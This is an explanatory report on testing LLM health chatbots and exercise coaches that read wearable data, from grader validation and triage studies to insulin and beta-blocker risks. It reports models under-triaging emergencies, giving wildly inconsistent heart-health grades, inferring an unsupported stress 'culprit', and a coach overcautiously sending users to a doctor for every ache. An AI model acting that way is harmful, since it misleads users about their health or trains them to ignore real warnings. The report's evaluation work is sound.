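The team compared RubricsTree with an LLM grader based on the SHARP framework, using six human experts as the standard. The intraclass correlation with the experts was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for the SHARP grader. Cohen's kappa, the agreement measure used in the sleep studies, was 0.787 for RubricsTree and 0.431 for the SHARP grader. These results apply to the automated form of SHARP, not to its clinical raters.

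The researchers also deliberately corrupted the information behind the replies and checked whether each grader lowered its score. The table shows how often each grader did, as a range across four question types.

| What the researchers changed | RubricsTree | SHARP-based grader |
|---|---|---|
| Removed care instructions | 63–76% | 40–69% |
| Removed user data | 67–89% | 23–36% |
| Added unsafe instructions | 94–97% | 56–71% |
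| Replaced readings with false values | 97–100% | 49–58% |

The SHARP-based grader scored replies 12% to 15% higher on average when user data was missing. A likely reason is that general answers make fewer specific claims to criticise. This is a serious fault in a safety check, because the scores would steer a developer who trusted them towards advice that ignores the person. An LLM grader can share a weakness with the LLM it grades, and this fault resembles the one in the planning test, where plain Gemini almost never checked for missing data.

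RubricsTree's detection rates would be lower in use. The researchers counted a success when the spoiled reply scored lower than a reply written from the correct information, but a developer monitoring live conversations has no second reply for comparison. A grader also needs the true heart rate to recognise a false one, so if the watch is wrong, the grader will usually make the same mistake as the agent.

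RubricsTree's scoring can also hide a serious failure, because each branch of the tree divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If the top level has two branches, each splits into five, and each of those holds four checks, then each of the 40 checks counts for 2.5% of the total. With all of them active, a reply that fails only the check about sending a person with chest pain to emergency care would score 97.5%. Some safety failures should make a reply fail regardless of what else it gets right, which an average cannot do.

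The selection step agreed with the experts' choice of relevant checks about 81% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may leave out rare checks that are critical for safety. They also acknowledge that only one of the six experts in the comparison was a physician. This appears to be the same physician who helped design the tree, so the high agreement partly shows that RubricsTree reproduces its designers' views. A larger round of ratings with more physicians is under way.

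Developers can also use the checks to improve a model. The team gave them to Gemini and GPT models as guidance and had each model revise its answer once after feedback. Scores on difficult questions from HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, rose by 19% to 66% relative to each model's starting score. Because other people wrote the HealthBench criteria, the gain is unlikely to come only from fitting answers to RubricsTree's checks. But once a developer trains a model on a set of checks, a high score on those checks is no longer independent evidence of safety, and physicians who have not seen the checks need to review the model's replies again.

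## ChatGPT Health, Google Health and Apple: chatbots reading watch data in public use

The public began using chatbots that read watch data while researchers were testing Google's prototype. OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to its first users in January 2026. Google Health, the app for Fitbit and Pixel watches, now has an AI coach and a set of health warnings called Health Guardian. Apple, whose watch supplies much of the data, began a study in November 2026 of how people use AI for health questions. Little independent evidence exists about any of these products, and the two best-known studies of chatbot health advice used written cases with no wearable data.

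### What the products take in and promise

At launch, ChatGPT Health could read US medical records, apps such as MyFitnessPal, and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of data from watches and other apps. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI said the product would help users understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and see patterns over time, but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI said more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' replies over 600,000 times, and that it evaluates the model with HealthBench, which it built with physicians. The launch post gives no figures for how often replies were harmful or how accurately the model reads watch data.

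In January, people had to join a waiting list for ChatGPT Health, and their health conversations stayed in a separate part of ChatGPT. By autumn, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature was rolling out to US users on free and paid plans, and ChatGPT could use the connected data in any conversation if the user allowed it. Data from WHOOP, Oura and Garmin devices arrives through Apple Health, although some of the makers' own scores may not transfer. Users can also list their illnesses, medicines and family history, which should help prevent some errors, such as misinterpreting a slow pulse caused by beta-blockers.

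The bigger change for safety is that ChatGPT can now send an update without being asked, either when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in the Apple Health data. These notices in effect screen everyone who connects a watch, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions mostly reaches people who already wonder about their health. The help page doesn't state how often the notices are wrong. The disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment is the same as in January.

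Google Health's coach is a different system from the research agent that physicians rated. The Health Guardian features check for possible problems. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) describes one of them, Blood Pressure Trends, a monthly report that may warn the wearer of high blood pressure. Google says clinical research supports the feature, but the small print limits it to "general wellness and informational purposes only" and excludes diagnosis, treatment and prevention. This wording also matters legally because it is part of the product's intended use.

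Google and OpenAI tell users to consult a professional about medical problems, but many don't. Boxall cites a UK poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had looked at their health data without understanding it. More than 60% searched online for answers, and only 28% consulted a medical professional. Over a month, Boxall showed breathing rate, heart rate variability and blood oxygen readings to doctors, nurses and paramedics, who all told him that such devices are not very reliable. They ran their own tests and found nothing wrong.

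He acknowledges that this is one person's experience. The clinicians were probably too dismissive, since good watches measure average heart rate well, but a clinician can't quickly tell during an emergency shift which of a watch's figures to trust. If doctors ignore the data, advising users to show it to a doctor is a weak safeguard, and the chatbot's interpretation may be the only one users get.

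### Ten years of watch data, graded from F to B

The most detailed public test of a chatbot on a long watch record comes from a column by Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post*, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). Fowler gave ChatGPT Health access to 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements that his Apple Watch had recorded over about a decade. He asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. His doctor disagreed, and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the analysis "baseless".

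When Fowler objected, ChatGPT described the grades as a blunt readout from device data and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He connected them and asked for a grade from A to F for his cardiovascular health over the past decade. This time he got a D. When he kept asking the same question, the grade varied between F and B. ChatGPT also lost track of his sex, age and some recent vital signs between conversations. It had his blood tests but sometimes left them out of the analysis.

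Anthropic's chatbot Claude also accepts Apple Health data. It gave Fowler's heart health a C, then grades between C and B- when he repeated the question. Its grades varied less than ChatGPT's, but were based on some of the same weak measurements.

One of those measurements was VO2 max, which the watch only estimates. Fowler cites independent research in which Apple's estimates were 13% too low on average, so a person with a true value of 40 would typically see about 35 and look less fit than they are. ChatGPT also relied partly on heart rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement. It based much of its negative assessment on VO2 max even though it had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, which are better indicators of heart disease risk.

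Fowler found another fault when he charted his resting heart rate, which jumped whenever he bought a new Apple Watch. The devices may not have been measuring it in the same way. ChatGPT had first advised him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. Now that ChatGPT sends notices about trends, some users could get a health warning because they replaced their watch. A simple safeguard would be to tell the model which device made each reading and have it check for a jump whenever the device changes.

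OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the wild swings. It said that ChatGPT may weigh the connected data sources differently between conversations, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbot output naturally varies, and that Claude gives general context, not personal clinical analysis.

MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) points out that ChatGPT had told Fowler the grade rested on watch data alone. Medicine also has no standard A-to-F grade for a heart, so the request arguably invited an arbitrary answer. But the physicians still disagreed after he added his records. ChatGPT also refused to predict when he would die, so it was able to decline a question it could not answer reliably.

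The column covers one man and names no model versions, so it doesn't establish an error rate for the current product. The changing grades are still better evidence of a problem than the F alone. Physicians could disagree about whether a healthy man deserves an A or a B, but even someone with no medical knowledge can see that an F and a B for the same ten years of data can't both be right. Any developer could also easily test for such inconsistency before release by repeating questions on thousands of records.

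Fowler's doctor also had his lipoprotein(a) checked, because high levels of this particle in the blood make heart disease more likely. ChatGPT and Claude had not proposed doing so. Fowler did find ChatGPT useful for plotting his data and for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Users can check the answers to such questions against their recorded data.

Questions about causes are harder to answer. David Shaywitz's *The Narrative Machine* (Timmerman Report, 2026) describes an engineer in India who gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect". But heart rate also rises with coffee, stairs and approaching deadlines, so a colleague who happens to attend the difficult meetings would be linked to a higher heart rate even if they weren't causing the stress. Zhu and colleagues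 found that small models made this kind of unsupported inference in most of their explanations. The engineer had also asked for a culprit, which makes a model more likely to name one.

### What a blood pressure alert means

The Apple Watch's hypertension notification looks for signs of lasting high blood pressure in the optical pulse signal but doesn't measure blood pressure itself. Apple's 2025 validation study reports a sensitivity of about 41% and a specificity of about 92%, so the watch alerts about 41 of every 100 people who have high blood pressure and wrongly alerts about 8 of every 100 who don't.

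As with the heart rhythm alerts discussed earlier, how likely an alert is to be correct depends on who gets it. The table applies Apple's rates to two groups of 1,000 people with no diagnosis. In the first group, 10% have high blood pressure, as might be true of young adults, and in the second, 40% do, as might be true of older people.

| | 10% have high blood pressure | 40% have high blood pressure |
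|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 41 | 164 |
| False alerts | 72 | 48 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 36% | 77% |
| People with high blood pressure who get no alert | 59 | 236 |
| Share of people without an alert who have high blood pressure | 7% | 30% |

A chatbot's explanation of the alert can be too alarming or too reassuring. Suppose a 25-year-old asks what the alert means, and the chatbot replies that the watch has detected high blood pressure. In the younger group, almost two out of three people who get the alert have normal blood pressure. After such a reply, some of them would worry for weeks, and a few might stop exercising, which would be bad for them.

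A 65-year-old might ask instead whether her blood pressure is all right. The chatbot could reassure her by accurately pointing out that her watch has sent no alert, her resting pulse is low and she sleeps well. But 30% of the people in the older group who get no alert have high blood pressure, and neither a low pulse nor good sleep rules it out. If she did get an alert, a chatbot could make the same mistake by citing her pulse and sleep to dismiss it, even though there is a 77% chance that the alert is correct.

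Both users should get much the same advice, which is to measure their blood pressure with a cuff over several days and take the readings to a clinician. The model also needs the person's age and other risk factors to assess how worrying the alert is, but ChatGPT sometimes failed to retain Fowler's age.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If a monthly report wrongly warned 8% of healthy people each time, and each month's result were independent, 63% of healthy users would get at least one false warning within a year (1 − 0.92¹² = 0.63). The real figure would be lower, because the same people would tend to get false warnings repeatedly. Google's Blood Pressure Trends is a monthly report, but Boxall gives no error rates for it, so readers can't do this calculation for Google's users from his account. The same is true of ChatGPT's notices about trends. Without a known error rate, a chatbot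 can't give users the probability that a warning is right.

### The triage test and its disputed 52%

Other researchers tested whether ChatGPT Health recognises an emergency. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and under-triage means giving advice that is less urgent than the case requires. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the New York hospital system, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 60 fictional cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians judged the urgency of each using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented each case to ChatGPT Health in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, sex or insurance, or added a person who played down the symptoms, and collected 960 replies. The study used no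 watch data.

Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies in a safety test and sent nearly 65% of the people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. Most of the problems involved worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. In one asthma case, it described early signs of respiratory failure but still advised the patient to wait.

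The study also examined a banner with a crisis line number that is supposed to appear when a user mentions suicide. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it appeared in only 4 of 14 cases with suicidal thoughts. According to the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, it appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when someone described how they intended to harm themselves.

OpenAI called the study "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. Its spokespeople said that health conversations usually take several turns, so users can answer questions and add detail, whereas the researchers asked for a verdict after one message. They also pointed out that only a limited number of people had access to the feature at the time. OpenAI has since begun offering it to US users generally.

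Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed criticism in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They examined the data Ramaswamy's team had released and found that the 52% rests on only four of the 60 cases. Two were asthma cases and two were ketoacidosis cases, and each pair had one version with measurements and one with symptoms only. Each case had 16 variations, which gave 64 replies, of which 33 were not urgent enough. The 52% excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled correctly. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health sent the ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department in 27 of 32 replies, so news reports that it misses ketoacidosis are too sweeping.

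Ramaswamy's team had also told the model to choose one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much such instructions affect the replies. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the cases to six general models through the developers' interfaces: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many of 12 replies advised going to the emergency department. Two LLM judges classified the free-text replies, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

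| Case | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's own style, free text | Patient's own style, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Overall under-triage | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Models looked much worse when they could answer freely, the opposite of what OpenAI's defence would suggest. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. A typical free-text reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to get medical care that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges counted this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 replies rated 20 as safe.

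The 52% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. Four cases can't represent emergency medicine, and 16 variations of a case are not 16 separate patients. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested ChatGPT Health, so their criticism doesn't show that the product is safe. The six models they tested also did badly on the asthma case without measurements, in every format. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send that patient to the emergency room, but the reviewing physician thought other answers were also defensible for someone who could still speak in full sentences. The letter format also doesn't readily explain why the suicide banner failed to appear.

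When the models answered freely, they over-triaged more often than they under-triaged on cases that included measurements (76 judgements against 34). On cases with symptoms only, the two errors were about equally common. Connecting a sensor could therefore help a chatbot catch some emergencies but also make it send more people to a doctor unnecessarily. However, the measurements in these cases were vital signs and laboratory values, and a model might give a noisy estimate from a watch the same weight. Checking this would require a test with real watch records.

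### When the patient has to ask

The written cases in both triage studies were unusually clear. In ordinary use, the patient has to decide what to mention, then understand the answer and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study led from Oxford and published in 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two each of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to choose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

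The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants had no wearable data to share. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so these models are now old.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

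GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it was given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, who often left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only partial information. Many participants also did not use a correct suggestion when they got one. Across the three models, a conversation mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

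Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models have more knowledge and are better at questioning users, so the exact percentages are out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but doubt that this will carry over to real users, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how people would do. When an LLM played the patient, it identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. This is a problem for any developer that relies on simulated users, as Google's team did for much of its testing.

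A connected watch might fix part of the first failure, because the model would get the pulse and sleep record even if the user forgot to mention them. It wouldn't detect the stiff neck or the sudden headache. The second failure would remain, and a longer reply full of personal figures could make the one important sentence harder to find. Bean's participants were also only acting as patients. Real patients know their own symptoms better and have more reason to pay attention, but they may be frightened or in pain. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, considers performance in real triage the decisive test for such products, and thinks human clinicians still triage patients better.

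### A claim of harm in court

Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice, according to a CBS News report cited in Arkolith's *OpenAI Brings Medical Records Into ChatGPT*. He says the advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI replied, much as in its disclaimers, that the chatbot is not a doctor and should not replace medical care.

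This is an allegation, and there is no mention of watch data in the account. User ratings probably wouldn't reveal a similar case, and the company may learn of the harm only from a lawyer. A court will also have to consider what Winters would have done without the advice. A disclaimer telling people to see a doctor doesn't settle that question if the rest of the conversation persuaded the user that they didn't need to.

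### What Apple's study can find out

Apple began the Apple Health AI Usage Study on 15 November 2026. Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that Apple plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States, and that the medical AI company OpenEvidence supplies the technology. Participants ask health questions in a special app, which answers from medical journals and links to its sources. Technopolis News' *Apple partners with OpenEvidence to study AI health answers* (2026) reports that the study will run for more than 12 months. Participants can rate the answers and complete monthly surveys. They can also share their resting heart rate, activity, sleep and laboratory results, which the app uses to personalise its suggestions. The app can also direct them to a suitable doctor.

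Apple's study aims to learn how people engage with, understand and evaluate health AI in everyday life, according to Apple vice president Sumbul Desai in Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026). It would fill a gap left by Google's and Oxford's experiments, in which participants played other people, because Apple's participants will ask about their own health over many months. The study could show what they ask after a bad night's sleep or a warning from their watch, whether they open the sources, and whether their trust changes with experience.

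The study is much less suited to showing that the advice is safe or improves health. The published descriptions mention no control group. Comparing people who share their watch data with those who don't would have the same problem as comparing a coach's users with non-users. Apple could isolate the effect of the data by randomly assigning some willing participants to get answers without it. Participants must be at least 21 and have an iPhone 15 or newer, and the phone requirement will leave out many poorer people. Volunteers are also likely to be more interested in their health than most people.

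The study is large enough that it could detect rare harms, but only if Apple looks for them. If Apple followed all 200,000 people reliably and found no serious injury, the true rate would probably be below about 1 in 67,000. Ratings and monthly surveys won't provide reliable follow-up, because a participant who stayed at home with a heart attack after a reassuring answer may never fill in another survey, and one who escaped harm by luck won't know there was anything to report. To find such cases, Apple would need to link the conversations to later hospital records and have physicians review a sample of the answers, including those users liked.

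## Exercise coaching by language model for people with chronic conditions

An exercise coach poses a slower risk than the missed emergencies that the triage studies tested for, because the user acts on its advice several times a week. A plan that suits most adults can harm someone who takes insulin or has heart failure. Researchers have followed real users of LLM coaches in a few small trials, none of which set out to recruit people with a chronic disease. For those patients, the evidence comes mainly from experts who judged written plans and from what physicians know about how exercise affects each condition.

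### What happened when people used the coaches

*GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford, tested a chatbot that interviews people about exercise and can look up three months of their phone and watch data. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) then built an app around a similar coach, with weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grows as the user completes activities. *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (Wang, Griffith and colleagues, 2025) tested HealthGuru, a sleep coach that reads data from an Oura ring.

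| Coach and model | Participants | Comparison | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCoach (GPT-4) | 16 adults aged 21–71 | None for users | One supervised hour | Users found the advice personal and practical |
| HealthGuru (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) | 16 adults aged 18–44 | A plainer chatbot with the same data; everyone used both | 20 days on each, after 16 days of observation | 22 minutes more sleep a night, no significant change in sleep score |
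| Bloom (GPT-4o) | 54 adults aged 19–68 | The same app without an LLM, by random assignment | Four weeks | Both groups became more active, with no advantage for the LLM |

None of the three studies lists injuries or other adverse events among its outcome measures. Even if none of the 26 people who used Bloom's LLM coach was harmed, the true rate of harm over four weeks could be as high as about one in nine.

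The GPTCoach team limited coaching to a single supervised session because they considered open-ended coaching riskier than an ordinary health app. Their main contribution to safety is the coach's design, which takes it through a fixed series of topics and uses a separate LLM call to check that each is finished before the next begins. They chose this design because plain GPT-4 tended to wander off topic and give unsolicited advice. One of the topics is whether health problems or injuries have ever interfered with the user's exercise.

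Bloom is the better test of whether an LLM makes people more active. Participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the study, and the share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. At first, the step increase was an estimated 692 a day smaller in the LLM group than in the other group, and the gap narrowed by about 229 steps a day each week, but either figure could be due to chance. Jörke and colleagues note that detecting a small difference would have taken hundreds of participants. Some of the improvement in both groups may not come from the app, because the study ran in May and June after a baseline that began in winter, and participants filled in weekly surveys and received at least $126.

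The LLM did change how people felt about exercise. Its users spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group, and their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the other group. The researchers suggest that such attitudes help people keep exercising in the long run, which is plausible, but the study lasted four weeks and so couldn't test this.

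Some users with physical problems found the coach especially helpful. One with foot trouble could adapt the exercises, which ordinary programmes had not allowed. Another, recovering from a car accident, compared its encouragement to a physical therapist's. But one participant found it "overprotective", and another complained that it told them to see a doctor whenever they mentioned feeling unwell. People who get this advice for every ache learn to ignore it, even when they do need a doctor.

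Three problems make HealthGuru's result less certain. Wang and colleagues compared eight sleep and activity measures, and with eight independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is about one in three. The two significant results, for sleep duration and activity score, have identical test statistics and p-values, which may be a copying error. The extra 22 minutes of sleep were measured by a ring, and rings can record lying still as sleep.

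HealthGuru chooses its activity suggestions with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. For each activity, the bandit estimates the sleep score that would follow given the time of day, temperature and weather, adds a bonus for activities it has little data on, and picks the one with the highest total. An LLM then adapts the suggestion to the conversation. The bandit does not take illness into account, so HealthGuru suggested an outdoor walk to a man who was recovering from COVID. It switched to gentle stretching and yoga after he told it about his illness, so the correction depended on him knowing that this mattered and mentioning it.

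### The 16-week comparison with human coaches

In *GPT-4 as a Virtual Fitness Coach*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) took the measurements of one 24-year-old woman in Chongqing, China, and asked GPT-4 and three gym coaches to write 16-week weight-loss plans for her. Five experts then scored the plans without knowing who had written them. The paper reports only those scores, with no results on weight loss, fitness or injuries. The study compared written plans, although other authors have cited it as a 16-week test of GPT-4 against human coaches.

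GPT-4 scored 12.8 out of 16 for personalisation and the coaches scored 11.5. The coaches led by no more than 0.2 points on effectiveness, safety and comprehensiveness. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the Chongqing team concluded that the plans were of comparable quality. However, the confidence interval for safety includes a 3.6-point lead for the coaches, which would be large on this scale. The safety and comprehensiveness scores are also swapped between the abstract and the results table, though the interval is about as wide either way.

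The researchers screened the woman with a standard exercise-readiness questionnaire before anyone wrote a plan. GPT-4 therefore did not have to assess whether exercise was safe for her, which is the hardest part of coaching someone with a chronic condition.

Later accounts of the study have left out these limits. *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* (Chembakassery, Nair and Prassanna, 2026) describes it as a comparison over a 16-week programme that validates the potential of autonomous coaching. *Should AI Be Your Personal Trainer?* (Zucker, 2026) repeats the claim from the study's 2025 journal version that GPT-4's plans were as effective and safe as those of human coaches.

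### A large trial with a different kind of AI

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial of automated coaching for people at risk of disease. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood glucose above normal but below the level for diabetes) to either a fully automated app or a remote programme led by humans. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met a combined target based on weight, physical activity and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months.

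The trial was designed to show that the app was not worse than human coaching by more than a set margin, and it did. It lasted 13 times as long as the Bloom study, had almost seven times as many participants and measured a blood result as well as behaviour.

The app was almost certainly not an LLM coach. ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) describes an app that used a connected scale and chose its push notifications by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which messages are followed by the desired behaviour. The trial also began in October 2021 (Jennings, 2025, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching*), more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

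Headlines about "AI-powered" coaching obscure this difference. It matters for safety because a program that chooses when to send reminders has few ways to give dangerous advice, whereas an LLM can write a new training plan for anyone who asks. The trial's participants were also at fairly low risk, because people with prediabetes don't normally take insulin. The trial is good evidence that software can replace some human coaching, but it provides little evidence about whether an LLM can safely coach people who are already ill.

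### What experts found in the written plans

Before a patient starts an exercise plan, someone has to decide whether they need medical clearance, a clinician's agreement that it is safe to start. The American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) recommends clearance for inactive people with known heart, metabolic or kidney disease, and for anyone with symptoms that suggest such a disease. Many other people can start gentle exercise without it.

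In *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot*, Zaleski and colleagues (2024) checked ChatGPT's exercise recommendations for 26 groups of people against a reference standard. The answers covered 41% of the content they should have included, and 91% of what they did include was accurate. Slightly more than half of the errors concerned medical clearance. The chatbot's main fault was omission, which is hard for a patient to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true.

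In *Using artificial intelligence for exercise prescription in personalised health promotion* (2023), Dergaa and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 30-day exercise programmes for five invented patients, whose conditions included high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. The plans were generally safe but too cautious, often staying at moderate intensity when some patients could have progressed after two or three weeks. Five patients are too few to estimate an error rate for any disease.

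These results are now out of date, as are most of those in *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). This review of 20 studies, based on a search in April 2024, reports a pooled accuracy of 71%, but that figure combines tasks as different as cancer screening and psychiatric advice. Fifteen of the studies had no human participants. The three that gave an LLM to patients had 24 to 72 participants each, lasted two weeks and relied on interviews or focus groups, so they recorded patients' opinions of ChatGPT 3.5 but did not measure its effect on their health.

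Newer models write better plans, but problems with screening persist. *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* (2026) reviews ten studies of AI-written training programmes, some of which used ChatGPT 4.5 and Gemini. The programmes were moderate to good overall, and some were hard to tell from those of human coaches. However, they had recurring problems with individual health screening and with moderate-to-hard exercise, and people often had to revise them. Detailed, structured prompts improved the plans considerably. This should help coaches who know what to include, but Bean and colleagues found that ordinary users often leave out important facts.

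Developers can also try to catch unsafe replies before users see them. In Bloom, an LLM checks each message for five kinds of harm, including injury or overexertion, and another prompt rewrites any message that fails. On 100 test cases written by outside researchers, the filter caught 96% of the harmful replies and 88% of those involving bodily harm. After rewriting, the same filter classed only 0.2% of the harmful messages as still harmful, but it would miss the same kinds of error in the rewritten messages as in the originals.

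The filter would also pass a suggestion to jog for 20 minutes if the user had recently had a heart attack but had not mentioned it. The four experts who helped define the harms had backgrounds in clinical psychology, AI testing and health coaching, and Jörke and colleagues list no physician among them. High ratings for finished text are also limited evidence of safety. In Tan, Zhao and colleagues' *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), medical students gave a small sleep-guidance model 4.99 out of 5 for safety, and physicians rated most of the summaries from Google's agent as harmless, but neither team tracked what happened to people who acted on the advice.

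### A heart-rate zone that a beta-blocker puts out of reach

Fitness software often sets exercise intensity as a percentage of maximum heart rate, which it estimates as 220 minus age. For a 60-year-old, the formula gives 160 beats per minute. A coach that targets 70% to 80% of maximum will set a zone of 112 to 128.

Suppose this person takes a beta-blocker for high blood pressure. The drug reduces the effect of adrenaline on the heart, so the pulse rises less with effort. If the highest pulse they can reach is 120, the calculation changes as follows.

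| | Formula: maximum of 160 | This person: maximum of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct zone for 70–80% effort | 112–128 | 84–96 |
| What the 112–128 zone demands | 70–80% of maximum | 93–107% of maximum |

Reaching the bottom of the recommended zone requires nearly all-out effort, and reaching the top is impossible. At a pulse of 95, the person would be at 79% of their real maximum, which is the intended intensity. But the watch would show them 17 beats per minute below the zone, and the coach would tell them to speed up.

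The pulse reading and the arithmetic are correct, but the calculation doesn't account for a medicine the person takes that limits their heart rate. The coach could have found out about it by asking, "Do you take any medicine for your heart or blood pressure, or any other medicine that slows your pulse?" GPTCoach's question about health problems that have interfered with exercise could miss the medicine, because someone whose blood pressure is under control can truthfully say no. Asking only about heart disease could also miss it, since doctors prescribe beta-blockers for migraine and tremor too.

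Watch data can't replace asking a person whether they take a beta-blocker. Months without a heart rate above 120 beats per minute would be consistent with taking one, but also with never exercising hard.

Once the coach knows about the drug, it should follow the ACSM's approach and base the target heart rate on an exercise test taken while the person is on their usual medicine. Subtracting a fixed number of beats is unreliable because the drug's effect varies with the person and the dose. If there is no test result, the ACSM uses perceived effort, so the coach should drop the heart-rate zone and ask how hard the exercise feels. As a simple guide, a person exercising at moderate effort can talk but not sing.

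### Exercise on insulin

Beta-blockers can also hide the trembling and pounding heart that warn of low blood glucose, which makes them a particular concern for people who take insulin.

Working muscles draw glucose from the blood. In a healthy person, the pancreas responds by releasing less insulin and the liver by releasing more glucose, so blood glucose stays fairly steady. Someone who has injected insulin can't reduce the dose afterwards, so the insulin and the exercise lower glucose together. The muscles also remain more sensitive to insulin for hours after exercise, so an evening run can cause dangerously low glucose during sleep. Sulfonylureas, tablets that make the pancreas release insulin, carry a similar risk. Very intense exercise can instead raise glucose for a time.

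The American Diabetes Association encourages people with diabetes to exercise. Its *Standards of Care* say that people who take insulin, or tablets that make the body release more insulin, may need extra carbohydrate if their glucose is below 90 mg/dL (5.0 mmol/L) before they start, depending on the planned exercise and whether they can lower their insulin dose.

A coach therefore has to ask which diabetes medicines the person takes, when they last took insulin and what their glucose is now. A glucose sensor can provide only the last of these, and step and sleep records provide none of them.

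Even rescheduling a workout can affect safety. Bloom's users liked being able to move a missed session to another time of day. But if someone on insulin moves a run from the morning to the evening, the risk of low glucose shifts into the night, when they may not wake up to treat it. A filter that checks only the text would miss this difference because the exercise itself would be the same.

### Heart failure and irregular rhythms

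In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs, or can do so only at abnormally high pressure. Exercise still helps most stable patients, and the 2022 US heart failure guideline strongly recommends training for those able to do it. Exercise is most dangerous when the condition is getting worse and fluid is building up in the lungs and legs. Exertion can then cause severe breathlessness or a dangerous heart rhythm, and the patient needs treatment before exercising again.

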